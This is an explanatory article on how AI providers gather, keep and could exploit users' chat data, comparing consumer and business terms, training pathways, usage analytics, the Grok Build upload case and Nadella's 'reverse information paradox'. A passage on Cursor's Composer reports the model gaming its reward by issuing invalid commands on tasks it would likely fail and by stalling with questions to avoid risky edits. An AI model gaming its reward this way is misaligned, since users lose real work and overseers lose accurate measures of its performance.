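# How AI providers can use what users tell them against those users: data, market power and proof

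## What do AI providers learn from users, and what do their terms allow?

An AI provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, is a company that runs an AI model and offers it to others. People use these models through a chatbot (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini) or through software that another firm has built on a model. Either way, the provider usually receives whatever they type, paste or upload. It can keep that material, study it and train new models on it, within limits set partly by law and partly by the provider's own terms. Some of the people and firms who supply the material may later have interests that conflict with the provider's.

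Different users have different things at stake. Consumers ask about their health, money and families. Researchers and inventors test unpublished ideas. Software developers who build on a model pass their own customers' requests through it, and the provider can see from the volume and kind of requests which products are doing well. Large firms submit contracts, code and plans, but they have lawyers to read the terms and sometimes enough bargaining power to negotiate them.

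Interaction data means everything a user's activity leaves with the provider: prompts, files, the model's answers, corrections, ratings, tool use, and account data. The legal scholar Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, also counts device and location signals, the "memories" some chatbots store about users, and the flags that safety software attaches to conversations. Unlike a search query, which is a few words long and usually stands alone, a chatbot conversation contains the reasoning around the question, often over many sessions.

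Suppose a two-person firm sells planning software to repair companies. Over several weeks, its founders use a chatbot to work out a new scheduling method that rearranges the day's visits when one job overruns. The chatbot's provider then has the method, the code, the failed attempts, the founders' corrections of the model's suggestions, and their remarks about which customers would pay for the result. A rival who bought the finished product would learn much less.

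Economists call it information asymmetry when one party to a transaction knows relevant facts that the other cannot see. The founders cannot see what the provider keeps, how it uses what it keeps, or what record of that use exists. These are separate matters, since a provider may store a conversation for years without anyone opening it, or use it within a week and then delete it. There may also be a record that the user cannot consult. According to OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ*, the company monitors and logs all access to user content, but OpenAI holds the log. The founders have private knowledge too, since they know whether the method is new and whether it works. The provider may hold their conversation without anyone there having noticed it among the rest.

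How much the asymmetry matters depends partly on market power, the ability to raise prices or worsen terms without losing so many customers that the change is unprofitable. A user who dislikes one provider's terms can escape them only if a comparable provider offers better ones. Christakis cites figures from Similarweb, a web traffic firm, showing that ChatGPT received 64.5% of worldwide visits to AI chatbot sites in January 2026 and Gemini received 21.5%. Traffic shares are weak evidence of market power, because users can open an account with a second chatbot in a minute. Some users also run freely downloadable models on their own hardware, so their conversations never reach a provider, though Christakis notes that these models are usually smaller and less capable and that most consumers lack the equipment and skill to run them.

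### What two studies found in the consumer terms

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, examined six US developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They started with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, followed its links, and opened an account with each chatbot to collect anything else a new user would see while signing up. This gave them 28 documents. They sorted the provisions by hand, using categories taken mainly from California's consumer privacy law, and a second team member checked each reading. They needed six documents to establish how OpenAI alone handled chats, and across the companies they repeatedly found practices that were described in help pages but missing from the main policy.

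King and colleagues' main finding is that all six developers appear to train on consumers' chats by default. The evidence is weaker for Amazon than for the other five, because its written policies didn't mention AI training. The finding for Amazon is based on a notice in the interface of its chatbot, Nova, which says that Amazon may review and retain interactions to improve its services, "including AI models". King and colleagues are inconsistent about whether Google offers an opt-out. They report finding no clear route in their text, but credit Google with one in their summary table. The companies also differed in which data they used. For example, Google reserved the right to train on files that users upload, while Microsoft excluded the contents of such files.

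Christakis compared fewer services but looked more closely at the screens where users make their choice. The study covers ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok (from xAI) and DeepSeek (from the Chinese company of that name), using policies, help pages and settings captured between 1 and 23 February 2026. It excludes business plans and access through an API, the channel through which other software uses a model. OpenAI labels its training switch "Improve the model for everyone". King and colleagues criticise this label as an appeal to guilt and add that most people never change a default anyway.

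| Chatbot | Training on consumer chats at the outset | Stated cost of opting out | Storage of chats after human review or a safety flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On | None; history stays | No separate period given |
| Gemini | On while "Keep Activity" is on | Loss of saved history; outside the EEA and UK, also of features that rely on it | Up to 3 years after review, even if the user deletes the activity |
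| Claude | On | None; storage falls from 5 years to 30 days | Flagged chats up to 2 years, safety scores up to 7 |
| Grok | On | None; access stays | No separate period given |
| DeepSeek | Policy permits it; default unclear | Unclear | No period given |

Both studies establish what providers have reserved the right to do, not what they have done with any particular conversation, because neither audited what happens inside the companies. Christakis explicitly describes opacity rather than abuse. A provider may never use a broad permission, but if its terms are narrow, users cannot confirm that it has kept to them.

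Consumers seem to expect companies to do less with their data than these terms allow. Of more than 2,000 US adults surveyed by Consumer Reports, 45% thought companies that operate chatbots should never store health information, and fewer than 29% accepted its use for training, according to January 2024 results cited by Christakis.

### What opting out leaves in place

If the two founders find the switch and turn it off, the provider should leave their new conversations out of future training. It cannot remove what a finished model has already learned, so the switch protects the later weeks of their work better than the earlier ones.

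Users can also undo their own opt-out without noticing. Christakis found that at OpenAI and xAI, clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down once lets the company train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out. Google's assurance likewise holds only for users who submit no feedback. Christakis does not list Anthropic here, but under its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), the company will also train on a conversation despite an opt-out if the user gives feedback on it or if its systems flag the conversation for safety review. When a user rates an answer, Anthropic stores the related conversation as part of the user's "Feedback", which it may use "however we choose", without payment. A founder is most likely to press thumbs-up just after seeing the scheduling method work.

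Providers use the word "improve" for several activities, and the switch may not control all of them. Christakis separates training new models on conversations, adjusting a model after its main training, building safety filters, and analysing how people use the product. Usage analytics groups and counts many conversations to see what users do. A provider can learn from it that small firms keep asking about rescheduling, without training any model on the founders' text.

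The terms support this, though Anthropic's are somewhat ambiguous. Anthropic may use consumers' inputs and outputs to provide and improve its services and "to develop other products and services, including training our models", unless the user opts out of training. Opting out probably stops only the training and leaves the other uses in place. If the condition covered the whole sentence, a user who opted out would also withdraw permission for Anthropic to provide the service, which makes little sense. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to consumers outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, are clearer. OpenAI may use content to "provide, maintain, develop, and improve" its services, and a separate clause lets users opt out of training alone.

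Both companies let users keep ownership of what they type. This protects the founders less than it might seem to, because they have also given the provider permission to use their prompts.

Google's "Keep Activity" setting controls both whether Gemini saves a user's chats and whether Google may use them to improve its models. A founder who wants to return to a chat the next day therefore has to leave the setting on. Even with it off, Google stores conversations for up to 72 hours. OpenAI lets users keep their full history with training switched off, so linking the two is a design decision that Google could reverse. Several providers also offer a temporary or private mode that keeps a session out of training, but users can't return to the chat afterwards.

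Grok's settings let users opt out of having their data used for training. But X, the social network through which many people use Grok, revised its terms in January 2026 so that a user's "Content" now includes prompts and outputs, and took a licence to use that content "for any purpose". According to Christakis, the licence appears to undercut the opt-out. It is unclear which would prevail in a dispute.

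Users can learn little by asking the chatbot, though that is the most obvious way to find out. On 23 February 2026, Christakis asked all five chatbots how likely it was that unpublished academic ideas from a consumer chat would leak to other users. Each called the risk very low or negligible, then recommended precautions such as opting out, using placeholders, or withholding the name of a new concept. DeepSeek's chatbot advised against sharing any idea one would not want to see "in a competitor's grant proposal". As Christakis concedes, a language model's account of its maker's data practices is poor evidence of those practices.

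### How long conversations last, and who reads them

How long Anthropic retains Claude interaction data depends on whether the user allows training. It keeps the data for five years if they do and for 30 days on its back-end systems if they refuse. Deleting a conversation overrides the longer period, which gives founders real control if they remember to do it. In 2025, King and colleagues listed Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as keeping some or all chats indefinitely. They thought all six providers kept at least some chats that long, mostly for safety investigations or quality checks.

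Every provider in Christakis's comparison allows people to read users' conversations under some conditions. OpenAI's staff may do so to investigate incidents, answer support requests, handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. Google warns Gemini users in bold type not to enter confidential information or anything they would not want a reviewer to see. OpenAI gives similar advice, but on a help page. Users typically cannot find out whether a reviewer has selected a particular conversation.

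The usual safeguard is to remove the link between a chat and the person who wrote it. Google disconnects the chat from the user's account before review, and Anthropic separates it from the user's identity. This protects a patient better than an inventor, because a reviewer who reads about an illness may never learn whose it is, but can use a scheduling method just as well without knowing who devised it. The removal also doesn't always succeed. King and colleagues cite the *Business Insider* reporters Goel and Webb, who interviewed contract workers reviewing chats for Meta. The workers reported routine access to identifying details, and the reporters identified at least one person from the chat data they saw. This is one of the few pieces of evidence in either study about what happens inside a company.

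### Anthropic's change of 2025, and what has happened since

Until the autumn of 2025, Anthropic was the exception among large providers in not training on consumers' conversations by default. Under its privacy policy at the time, it trained on them only if its safety systems flagged them, the user reported them (for instance, through the feedback buttons), or the user had explicitly opted in. Some people chose Claude for that reason.

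On 28 August 2025, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) announced a new arrangement for the Free, Pro and Max plans, including use of Claude Code, its programming tool, through those plans. Existing users saw a pop-up window with the new terms and a switch controlling whether their data could be used for training. They had until 8 October to choose, extended from 28 September, and after that they had to make a choice to keep using Claude. The same update introduced the five-year retention period. Anthropic said the data would make its models more capable and its detection of scams and abuse more accurate, and that longer storage would support both.

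Anthropic presented the update as giving users a choice. In *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, written for the Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes in online terms, Wheeler (2025) described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Both descriptions are true, but Wheeler's is more informative because it shows what happens to users who leave the switch alone. Under Anthropic's contract, training proceeds "unless you opt out". Christakis counts this among the more visible opt-outs of the five, because new users see the choice when they sign up. The change applied only to new or resumed chats, but a founder who reopened an old chat after accepting the terms brought that chat under the current setting.

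After the switch, none of the six developers in King and colleagues' study asked users for permission before training on their data. Firms that were smaller or had a different market position still competed on privacy. King and colleagues mention Apple, which did not train on user data, and Proton, which kept no chat logs.

The main positions have held since the two studies. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the revision of 8 July 2026 added detail on connected apps, identity checks and research studies but did not change users' control over training. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy*, an automated tracker, lists another revision on 10 September 2026, mainly to the disclosures for Korean residents. According to the 13 March 2026 version of OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI still trains ChatGPT on users' conversations unless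 they opt out. OpenAI also began using chats for another purpose in February 2026, when it started testing advertisements in ChatGPT. Christakis's findings on Google, xAI and DeepSeek date from February 2026, and King and colleagues' findings on Meta, Microsoft and Amazon date from May 2025. Several policies changed while King and colleagues were still reading them, so these older findings need checking before anyone relies on them.

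### Consumer terms and business terms

Most providers have two very different sets of terms. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the company "may not train models on Customer Content". It must also treat that content as the customer's confidential information, use it only to exercise its rights and perform its obligations under the contract, and destroy it promptly on request, except for backups and copies that the law requires it to keep. OpenAI likewise does not train by default on content from its business and education plans or its API. Some business customers also get zero data retention, which means the provider stores nothing after it has given the answer. This arrangement came into dispute in 2026. The wording of business contracts also has gaps, which matter mainly when a customer goes to court.

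Business customers can waive the protection by opting in to sharing their data, whereas consumers have to opt out. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* describe a Development Partner Program, in which customers can turn on a setting that lets the company train on their data. OpenAI lets organisations share evaluation and fine-tuning data, but sharing is off by default. If an organisation has enabled feedback, a member who presses thumbs-down in OpenAI's Playground, a test area for developers, can choose to send OpenAI the whole conversation up to that point, including files.

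The type of plan determines which terms apply, whatever the purpose of the work. King and colleagues describe a two-tiered system in which the public has weaker protection and paying customers have privacy by default. That is not quite right, because people on OpenAI's paid Plus and Pro plans share data by default, just as those on the free plan do, according to its *What if I want to keep my history on*. Anthropic likewise applies its consumer terms to Claude Code, and to its office assistant Cowork, whenever someone uses them through an individual plan. Our two founders are running a business and writing commercial code, but if each pays for an individual subscription, as people in very small firms easily might, consumer terms cover all of that work. The same prompts sent through the API would be covered by a promise of confidentiality.

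### Who may change the terms, and who may compete

All these promises come from documents that the provider can rewrite. Anthropic may revise its consumer terms "at our discretion", and a user who keeps using the service after the company posts the new version has agreed to it. OpenAI gives consumers at least 30 days' notice of changes that materially disadvantage them; other changes take effect on posting. For business customers, Anthropic's changes generally take effect 30 days after it posts them or gives notice, or at once if a change in the law prompted them, and they do not apply retroactively. OpenAI's separate *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, prevail over the customer's main agreement if the two conflict, so a firm that reads only its main agreement may not know which terms apply.

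A company whose product changes every few months has good reason to want flexible terms. Users who object to new terms can leave, but leaving is a weaker remedy here than with most services. The founders can stop paying for a chatbot and delete their chats, but they cannot take back what the provider has already learned from them. Christakis, in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, describes consumer protections as "overwhelmingly promise-based". The events of 2025 show that a company can openly withdraw such a promise for future conversations, with a pop-up window and a deadline.

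The terms also give each side unequal rights to use what it learns from the other. OpenAI forbids consumers to use its models' output to develop competing models, and a June 2025 copy of its business agreement applies the same rule to firms, subject to a "Permitted Exception". Anthropic's restriction is wider. Consumers may not use its services to develop "any products or services that compete with our Services", and business customers may not use them to build a competing product or service, whether or not it involves training a model.

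A ban on training rival models makes sense because a competitor could otherwise collect a model's answers in bulk and train a cheap imitation on them, without paying to develop the original. The case for banning ordinary competing products is weaker, and Anthropic's clause covers more of them as Anthropic expands its own range. If Anthropic started selling a planning tool for repair firms, then on a literal reading the founders would be in breach for using Claude to improve the product they were already selling.

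Anthropic reserves the right to use consumers' material to develop other products and services, with no exception for products that would compete with the user's own. OpenAI's right to develop and improve its services has no such exception either. Business customers are better protected, because Anthropic's duty of confidentiality restricts what it may do with their content. On an individual plan, the founders have accepted a restriction on competing with the provider without receiving a similar promise in return.

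## How could a user's idea reach a provider's product?

Even if a provider has permission to use a conversation, the ideas in it don't automatically reach its products. For the two founders to lose their scheduling method to their chatbot's provider, the method has to get from their chat into a model that suggests it to other people, or to an employee who helps decide what the provider builds. This could happen in several ways, some of which would pass on far more of the method than others.

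*Black Box Absorption* (Cao, 2025) describes what passes from user to provider as an "idea unit", the smallest piece of new content that someone could act on. A unit stays the same however it is worded, as long as it does the same thing. The founders' unit is a rule for deciding which visits to move when a job overruns. They could write it as code, a diagram or a few sentences of English, and anyone who understood one of these would have the rule. A provider could therefore delete every word the founders typed and still have the rule, if a model or an employee had learned it first.

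Cao reconstructs the life cycle of an idea unit from what providers publish about their models and data handling. The paper is conceptual and contains no measurements, so it describes a path that an idea could take but does not estimate how many ideas take it.

### From the chat log to the model

When the founders send a prompt, a small classifier may scan it for policy violations before the model answers, and another may scan the answer. The provider can then log the prompt, the answer and any safety flags. Automated filters pick some of the logged conversations for annotators, who rate, rank or rewrite the model's answers. Cao suggests that original and complex prompts are attractive candidates because they help train more capable models. This is plausible, but it is a guess about what providers look for. The provider cleans the chosen material, removes duplicates and combines it with other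 data. Finally, it trains a model on this data, adjusting the weights (the numbers that determine the model's answers) so that the model predicts the data better.

Christakis points out that training happens in periodic runs, so a model doesn't normally learn an idea from one user and pass it straight to the next. Providers openly train on consumer chats by default, but outsiders can't see whether a particular conversation remained in the training data after sampling and cleaning.

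A model trained on the founders' chats might memorise them, so that it can reproduce passages, or generalise from them, so that it can apply the method to a case it has never seen. Most research on leaks concerns memorisation, partly because researchers can easily check whether a model has reproduced something like a phone number. The founders have more to fear from generalisation, because a rival would gain far more from a chatbot that recommends their rule in fresh words than from a transcript of their chats.

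A model is much more likely to memorise a detail that is repeated in its training data. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, 2026) tested this by planting email addresses and phone numbers in fine-tuning data, then giving each model the text that preceded a planted detail and checking whether it supplied the detail. Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. One experiment used the same 50 details at every level of repetition. In that experiment, Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, recovered none of the details after one appearance, 36% after five and 90% after ten. Other models needed more repetition. In the main experiment, Gemma-3-1B recovered almost none through ten appearances and 62% at fifty.

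These models are tiny by commercial standards, and Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) found in *Hubble* that larger models memorise text after fewer repetitions. They trained models from scratch on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens (fragments of words), after inserting passages and biographies a known number of times. The same number of copies led to weaker memorisation in the larger collection, so memorisation depends on how common a text is relative to everything else. Timing mattered too. The final model had not memorised text that appeared only in the first quarter of training, while it memorised text confined to the last quarter better than text spread throughout.

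Commercial training datasets contain many trillions of tokens, so one firm's chats make up almost none of the data. This dilution protects the firm less if the provider uses conversations mainly in the training that follows the main run, because the chats would then come late and be part of a much smaller dataset. *Hubble* did not test that stage, and providers don't disclose what share of their late-stage data comes from users.

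### How many examples it takes to learn a method

In ordinary training, a model needs more exposures to a fact before it can use it. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports an experiment that used multiple-choice questions to test learning of invented facts. Accuracy rose quickly over the first 300 or so exposures and levelled off at around 1,000.

Varied examples of a fact can partly replace repetition in training. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught small Qwen3 models invented facts one at a time. For each fact, they trained either on the same statement in two fixed formats or on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. Models trained on the repeated statement could often recite a fact without being able to use it. For instance,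 a model might recite that an imaginary metal melts when cooled below −10 °C but fail to work out that a vessel made of the metal would melt if it held liquid nitrogen. These models' accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points higher when graders accepted mere recitation than when they didn't. For models trained on varied examples, the difference was only 3 or 4 points.

The founders' conversations look a lot like the varied examples. Over several weeks, the founders explain the rule, try it on difficult days, correct the model's misreadings and say why the usual approach fails. A provider that deliberately fine-tuned a model on those chats could probably teach it the method, although a scheduling method is more complicated than a fact about a metal. None of these experiments shows this happening by accident in an ordinary training run, where the founders' chats are mixed with millions of others.

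Later training also weakens such knowledge. After training on twenty facts, O'Neill and colleagues' models correctly answered 46% of questions about the earlier ones if every fact had come with varied examples, and 1% if every fact had come as a repeated statement. But a model may retain a trace of a fact even when it can't answer questions about it. When models trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact, the statement itself typically kept 69% of the increase in probability it had gained from training.

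*Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) argues that researchers have overstated the danger of word-for-word recall, especially for text that appeared fewer than four times in training. That seems right for a single chat. The dramatic counterexamples involve famous books. Christakis cites work by Cooper and colleagues in which Gemini 2.5 reproduced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel, but the researchers could prompt it with the book's own words, and copies and quotations of that book are widespread. A stranger trying to extract the founders' chats would not have their opening words to use as a prompt.

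Less direct influence is harder to rule out. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) used 1,320 specially written texts and found that a model that learns a new fact may start applying it where it doesn't belong. A trace of the founders' rule could appear in an answer about hospital rotas, and neither the founders nor the person asking would recognise it.

The chatbots' answers to Christakis's question about unpublished academic ideas are broadly consistent with this. All five opened with reassurance, then named training as the main way an idea could spread. ChatGPT rated the risk higher for "signature elements" such as a newly named concept or an original framework. Claude mentioned "a small theoretical possibility" of subtle influence, while Grok called the risk of a general influence within a narrow field "moderate-but-still-small". DeepSeek described a case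 of a user's confidential project information resurfacing in a separate session.

These details don't make the answers better evidence of what providers do, because a chatbot has no access to its maker's data pipeline and may describe an incident that never happened. The answers also left out the published research on memorisation. Christakis uses the answers only to show what users hear when they ask.

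### Corrections and kept edits as training signals

Providers can also learn from what users do with an answer. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has a Tab feature that suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, the company's own account by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how Cursor trains on whether programmers accept these suggestions. It uses reinforcement learning, a method that gives each of a model's actions a numerical reward and makes well-rewarded actions more likely.

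In Cursor's simplified example, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If *p* is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25, so the model does best by making a suggestion only when *p* is above 25%. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect users' reactions for the next training step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

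Cursor later applied a similar approach to Composer, its model for larger coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that each cycle takes about five hours, in which Cursor turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, updates the model's weights, tests the result and releases it. When Cursor compared versions on live users, edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. These gains are small, but Cursor can repeat the cycle several times a day.

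The rewards are crude, and Composer learned to exploit them. Cursor at first discarded cases in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to avoid losing reward by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the rewards to stop both behaviors.

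This kind of training reinforces text that the model itself wrote. Suppose the founders reject seven versions of their rescheduling routine and keep the eighth, which the model wrote under their direction. Training then makes code like the eighth version slightly more likely in similar situations, so the founders' idea enters the model through the model's own output. One kept edit has very little effect among billions of tokens, and Cursor's figures show a better coding assistant but no evidence that one customer's algorithm reached another.

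Narrower training could change that. Cursor says it is exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations or types of work. If a provider trained one on the activity of a few dozen firms that write scheduling software, the founders' firm would be one of them, and their direct rivals might use the result.

### Counting what users ask for

A product team can compete with the founders without knowing their method. The team may only need to know that thousands of repair firms ask a chatbot to rearrange their day and are unhappy with the answers. It could then work out its own method, perhaps with the company's model.

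Usage analytics can supply that kind of knowledge. In 2024, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic described a system called Clio. A model instructed to leave out identifying details summarises each conversation and records features such as its topic. Clio groups summaries with similar meanings, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio then arranges the groups into a hierarchy for analysts to browse. It drops groups that come from too few users and checks the remaining descriptions for private information. OpenAI took a simpler approach for *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues. Automated classifiers sorted a sample of consumers' messages by topic and purpose, so the researchers could count uses without reading the messages.

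These filters protect an original idea fairly well. If only the founders discuss their rule, it never forms a group large enough to appear. But the filters don't hide demand, because Clio reveals needs that many firms share. Neither publication shows that Anthropic or OpenAI chose a product this way, though it would be odd for a company to collect such counts and not share them with the people who plan its products.

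Other summaries are less anonymous. Christakis describes an Anthropic safety system that condenses individual interactions into summaries of whole accounts to detect abuse such as automated influence operations. If a provider used summaries like these commercially, it would learn much more about a firm than it could from Clio's groups. Dinneen and Vagle (2026), in *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition*, add that when many employees of one firm use the same model, their combined conversations could reveal more than any one of them knows. They also list ways to use customer material without training the main model on it, such as building tests for the model or tuning its standing instructions. Hard scheduling problems taken from the founders' chats would make a useful test, and whoever wrote it would learn what the founders were working on.

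### People who read conversations

An annotator who understands scheduling could grasp the founders' rule from one good explanation, whereas the small models in Noor and colleagues' experiments needed several copies to retain even a phone number. Christakis notes that content could also leak immediately, without any training, if the provider routes it to reviewers, shares it internally or adds it to a dataset for evaluators.

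Staff may also read chats for reasons other than safety. xAI, for example, allows authorised staff to read them to improve its models' performance. OpenAI binds its staff and contractors with confidentiality agreements. These should deter a contractor from selling a user's idea, but they don't obviously stop an employee from using it in OpenAI's own work.

Most reviewers are unlikely to pass a user's business idea to a product team. Someone who rates hundreds of answers for accuracy has little time to judge whether a scheduling rule is new, and rarely has a say in what the company builds. An engineer trying to find out why the model handles scheduling badly has more opportunity to judge the rule and more influence over the product. Neither Cao nor Christakis reports a case in which a reviewer passed a user's idea to a product team. Such a conversation would take place inside the company,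 so the lack of reported cases is weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

### Tools that send more than the user typed

So far the founders have chosen what to reveal. Users have less control with coding tools that run on their computers, because these tools automatically open files and send them to the provider's model. In July 2026, a pseudonymous researcher found that one such tool, xAI's Grok Build, went much further.

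cereblab (2026), in *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, intercepted the traffic between version 0.2.93 of the tool and xAI's servers, using repositories (project folders with their history of changes) that contained planted marker text. In one test the prompt told Grok Build to reply "OK" and open no files. The tool nevertheless uploaded the whole repository, and cereblab rebuilt it from the captured data, including the marked file and the record of earlier versions. The same thing happened with a second project. In a test on 12 gigabytes of random files, the tool had sent 5.10 gibibytes to storage by the time cereblab stopped recording, while the channel to the model carried only 192 kilobytes. The model can't have needed most of what xAI received.

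Turning off the "Improve the model" setting made no difference to the upload. cereblab says the tests prove that xAI received and stored the code, but do not show whether it trained on any of it. The Hacker News (2026) reported that in cereblab's comparison, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex sent no such bundle, although they do send the files they open. According to The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI's cloud* (2026), xAI had advertised that nothing from a user's codebase would reach its servers during a session.

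The uploads stopped on 13 July after xAI changed a setting on its own servers. The version of the software that cereblab was running hadn't changed, so a user couldn't have told from the installed version whether the uploads were on. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026), which uses xAI's newer name, quotes the company's assurance that it never retained code from customers with zero-data-retention agreements. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, promised to delete everything users had uploaded until then.

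*xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (Willison, 2026) includes a fuller reply from xAI. The company said that it had retained data by default during the early beta, except for customers with zero data retention, and that "when data upload was disabled, this choice was respected". That is hard to reconcile with cereblab's test, unless xAI meant a setting other than "Improve the model". cereblab found no setting that stopped the upload, but had not tried every type of account and configuration. xAI also released the tool's source code, and Willison found remnants of the upload function there, apparently disabled. He had seen no official explanation of why the tool collected whole repositories.

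xAI said in one sentence of its statement that the retained data had already been deleted, and in another that it was being deleted. On 14 July, cereblab wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the deletion was complete. Axios reported that it was unclear whether anyone at xAI had looked at the code, or how customers could check that it was gone.

This is the best-documented case of a provider obtaining more than its users meant to share. If the founders had used Grok Build that month, xAI could have received their finished method and the abandoned versions in the project's history. But no public evidence shows that any customer's code later influenced a model or a product.

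### Open or covert, stored or learned at once

Dinneen and Vagle write about business customers, most of whom have been promised that the provider won't train on their content. They call it "replacement through knowledge acquisition" when a provider extracts information from a customer's use of its models and then enters that customer's market. They classify the ways this could happen by whether the customer knows about it and whether the provider has to store the customer's data.

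Open acquisition can be a fair deal, such as a discount or a specialised model in exchange for data. It can also be pressure, if a provider with enough market power makes sharing a condition of access. Covert acquisition means breaking the contract or exploiting a gap in its wording. Today, either kind would normally require the provider to store the data, because providers collect data first and train a new version later. Dinneen and Vagle expect this to change with continual learning, in which a model would update itself directly from interactions as they happen, so the provider would need no lasting dataset.

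If models could learn from prompts without the provider storing them, zero data retention would lose much of its value. A provider could truthfully say that it had stored none of the founders' prompts while its model kept what it had learned from them. Cursor's five-hour cycle is a step in this direction, though Cursor still collects the interactions before training on them. The forgetting that O'Neill and colleagues measured suggests that reliable continual learning is some way off, at least for small models and simple methods. Dinneen and Vagle describe a risk and a motive, but they say it is unclear whether AI companies are acquiring customers' knowledge at all.

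They also name a limit that applies to every route. Some of the knowledge a rival would need may be tacit, so nobody could piece it together from prompts. The founders have learned from years of phone calls which dispatchers will ignore a schedule they didn't make themselves and which customers will accept a late change. Without that knowledge, a provider with a perfect copy of the algorithm might still build a product that repair firms abandon after a week.

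However, how much users leave untyped depends on their tools. Dinneen and Vagle point to note-taking devices that listen in the background and to agents built into a firm's daily work. If a founder lets an assistant transcribe those phone calls, the provider may hold a written record of part of that experience.

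## When does it pay a provider to use what it learns against its users?

A provider that has learned the founders' scheduling method may be better off not using it. A rival product would bring in sales, but it would cost money to build, the founders might stop paying for the model, and other customers might leave if they found out. Economists have long studied such choices, mostly for online marketplaces, and a few have recently modelled AI providers directly.

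### Arrow's paradox and Nadella's reversal

In a 1962 paper on why markets invest too little in invention, the economist Kenneth Arrow described a basic difficulty in selling information. A buyer can't tell what information is worth before seeing it, but after seeing it the buyer "has in effect acquired it without cost", as Arrow wrote in a passage quoted by PPC Land, a marketing news site. The founders would face this information paradox if they tried to sell their method to a larger software firm, because they would have to explain it before the firm would make an offer. Arrow suggested patents as a partial solution, since an inventor with a patent can describe an invention without giving away the right to use it.

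On 12 July 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in a post on X that AI puts the buyer in the seller's old position, which he called the reverse information paradox. A firm that pays for a model must also reveal its own knowledge to get useful answers, so it pays "once with money, and again with something even more valuable". The knowledge reaches the provider as "exhaust": the prompts people write, the tools their agents use, and especially the corrections they make when the model is wrong. The provider learns more and more about the customer, who learns very little about what the provider has learned.

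The two paradoxes are more alike than the name suggests, because in both cases whoever discloses the information loses control of it. But Arrow's seller discloses it once, to get a price, and knows what the buyer has seen. The founders disclose theirs in small pieces over several weeks as they seek help, so they can't tell which correction revealed the method. A patent would protect little of what they disclose, because much of it, such as which approaches failed and which customers would pay, isn't an invention.

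Nadella's remedy is a "trust boundary" around each firm's data, tests and adapted models, which nothing may cross without the firm's consent. Firms would write their own tests of what a good answer is, train models in environments they control, and remain able to replace any model with another. He also thinks AI companies apply a double standard, because they claim a fair-use right to train on public data but restrict what customers may do with a model's outputs, while reserving the right to learn from those customers.

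As PPC Land notes, the essay doesn't estimate how much value passes to providers or cite research that measures it. It also doesn't explain how a small company could build its own training environment, and the two founders certainly could not build one. The claim that customers pay twice also assumes that providers use what they receive. If they do, customers get some of the second payment back as a better model.

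### Three objections to Nadella

Microsoft sells the private cloud environments and model-switching software that Nadella recommends, as both The Next Web's *Nadella says you pay for AI twice* and Nolan (2026), in *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much*, point out. Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, had made a similar complaint about AI companies earlier that month, and Palantir also sells a product that addresses it. These commercial interests don't make the argument wrong, but they may explain what it leaves out. Nadella directs his warning at companies that make models, yet King and colleagues found that Microsoft itself appears to train on consumers' chats by default.

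In an earlier post, on 14 June, Nadella also urged firms to make their models replaceable. Writing in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, Sofi accepts much of this advice but objects to where it would lead. If customers can easily swap one model for another, models become cheaper, and the profit moves to what customers must still buy alongside them, which is computing power and the tools for storing and using their data. Microsoft sells both through its Azure cloud. Sofi compares this with MS-DOS, the operating system that Microsoft licensed to any maker of personal computers. The makers undercut one another, and the profit went to Microsoft.

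Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about 63% of the cloud market, by Sofi's figures. A firm that builds its records and software around one cloud may have to rebuild much of it to leave. The founders could therefore stop depending on an AI provider but end up depending on a cloud company. Sofi is concerned with bargaining power here and doesn't argue that cloud companies study what their customers store.

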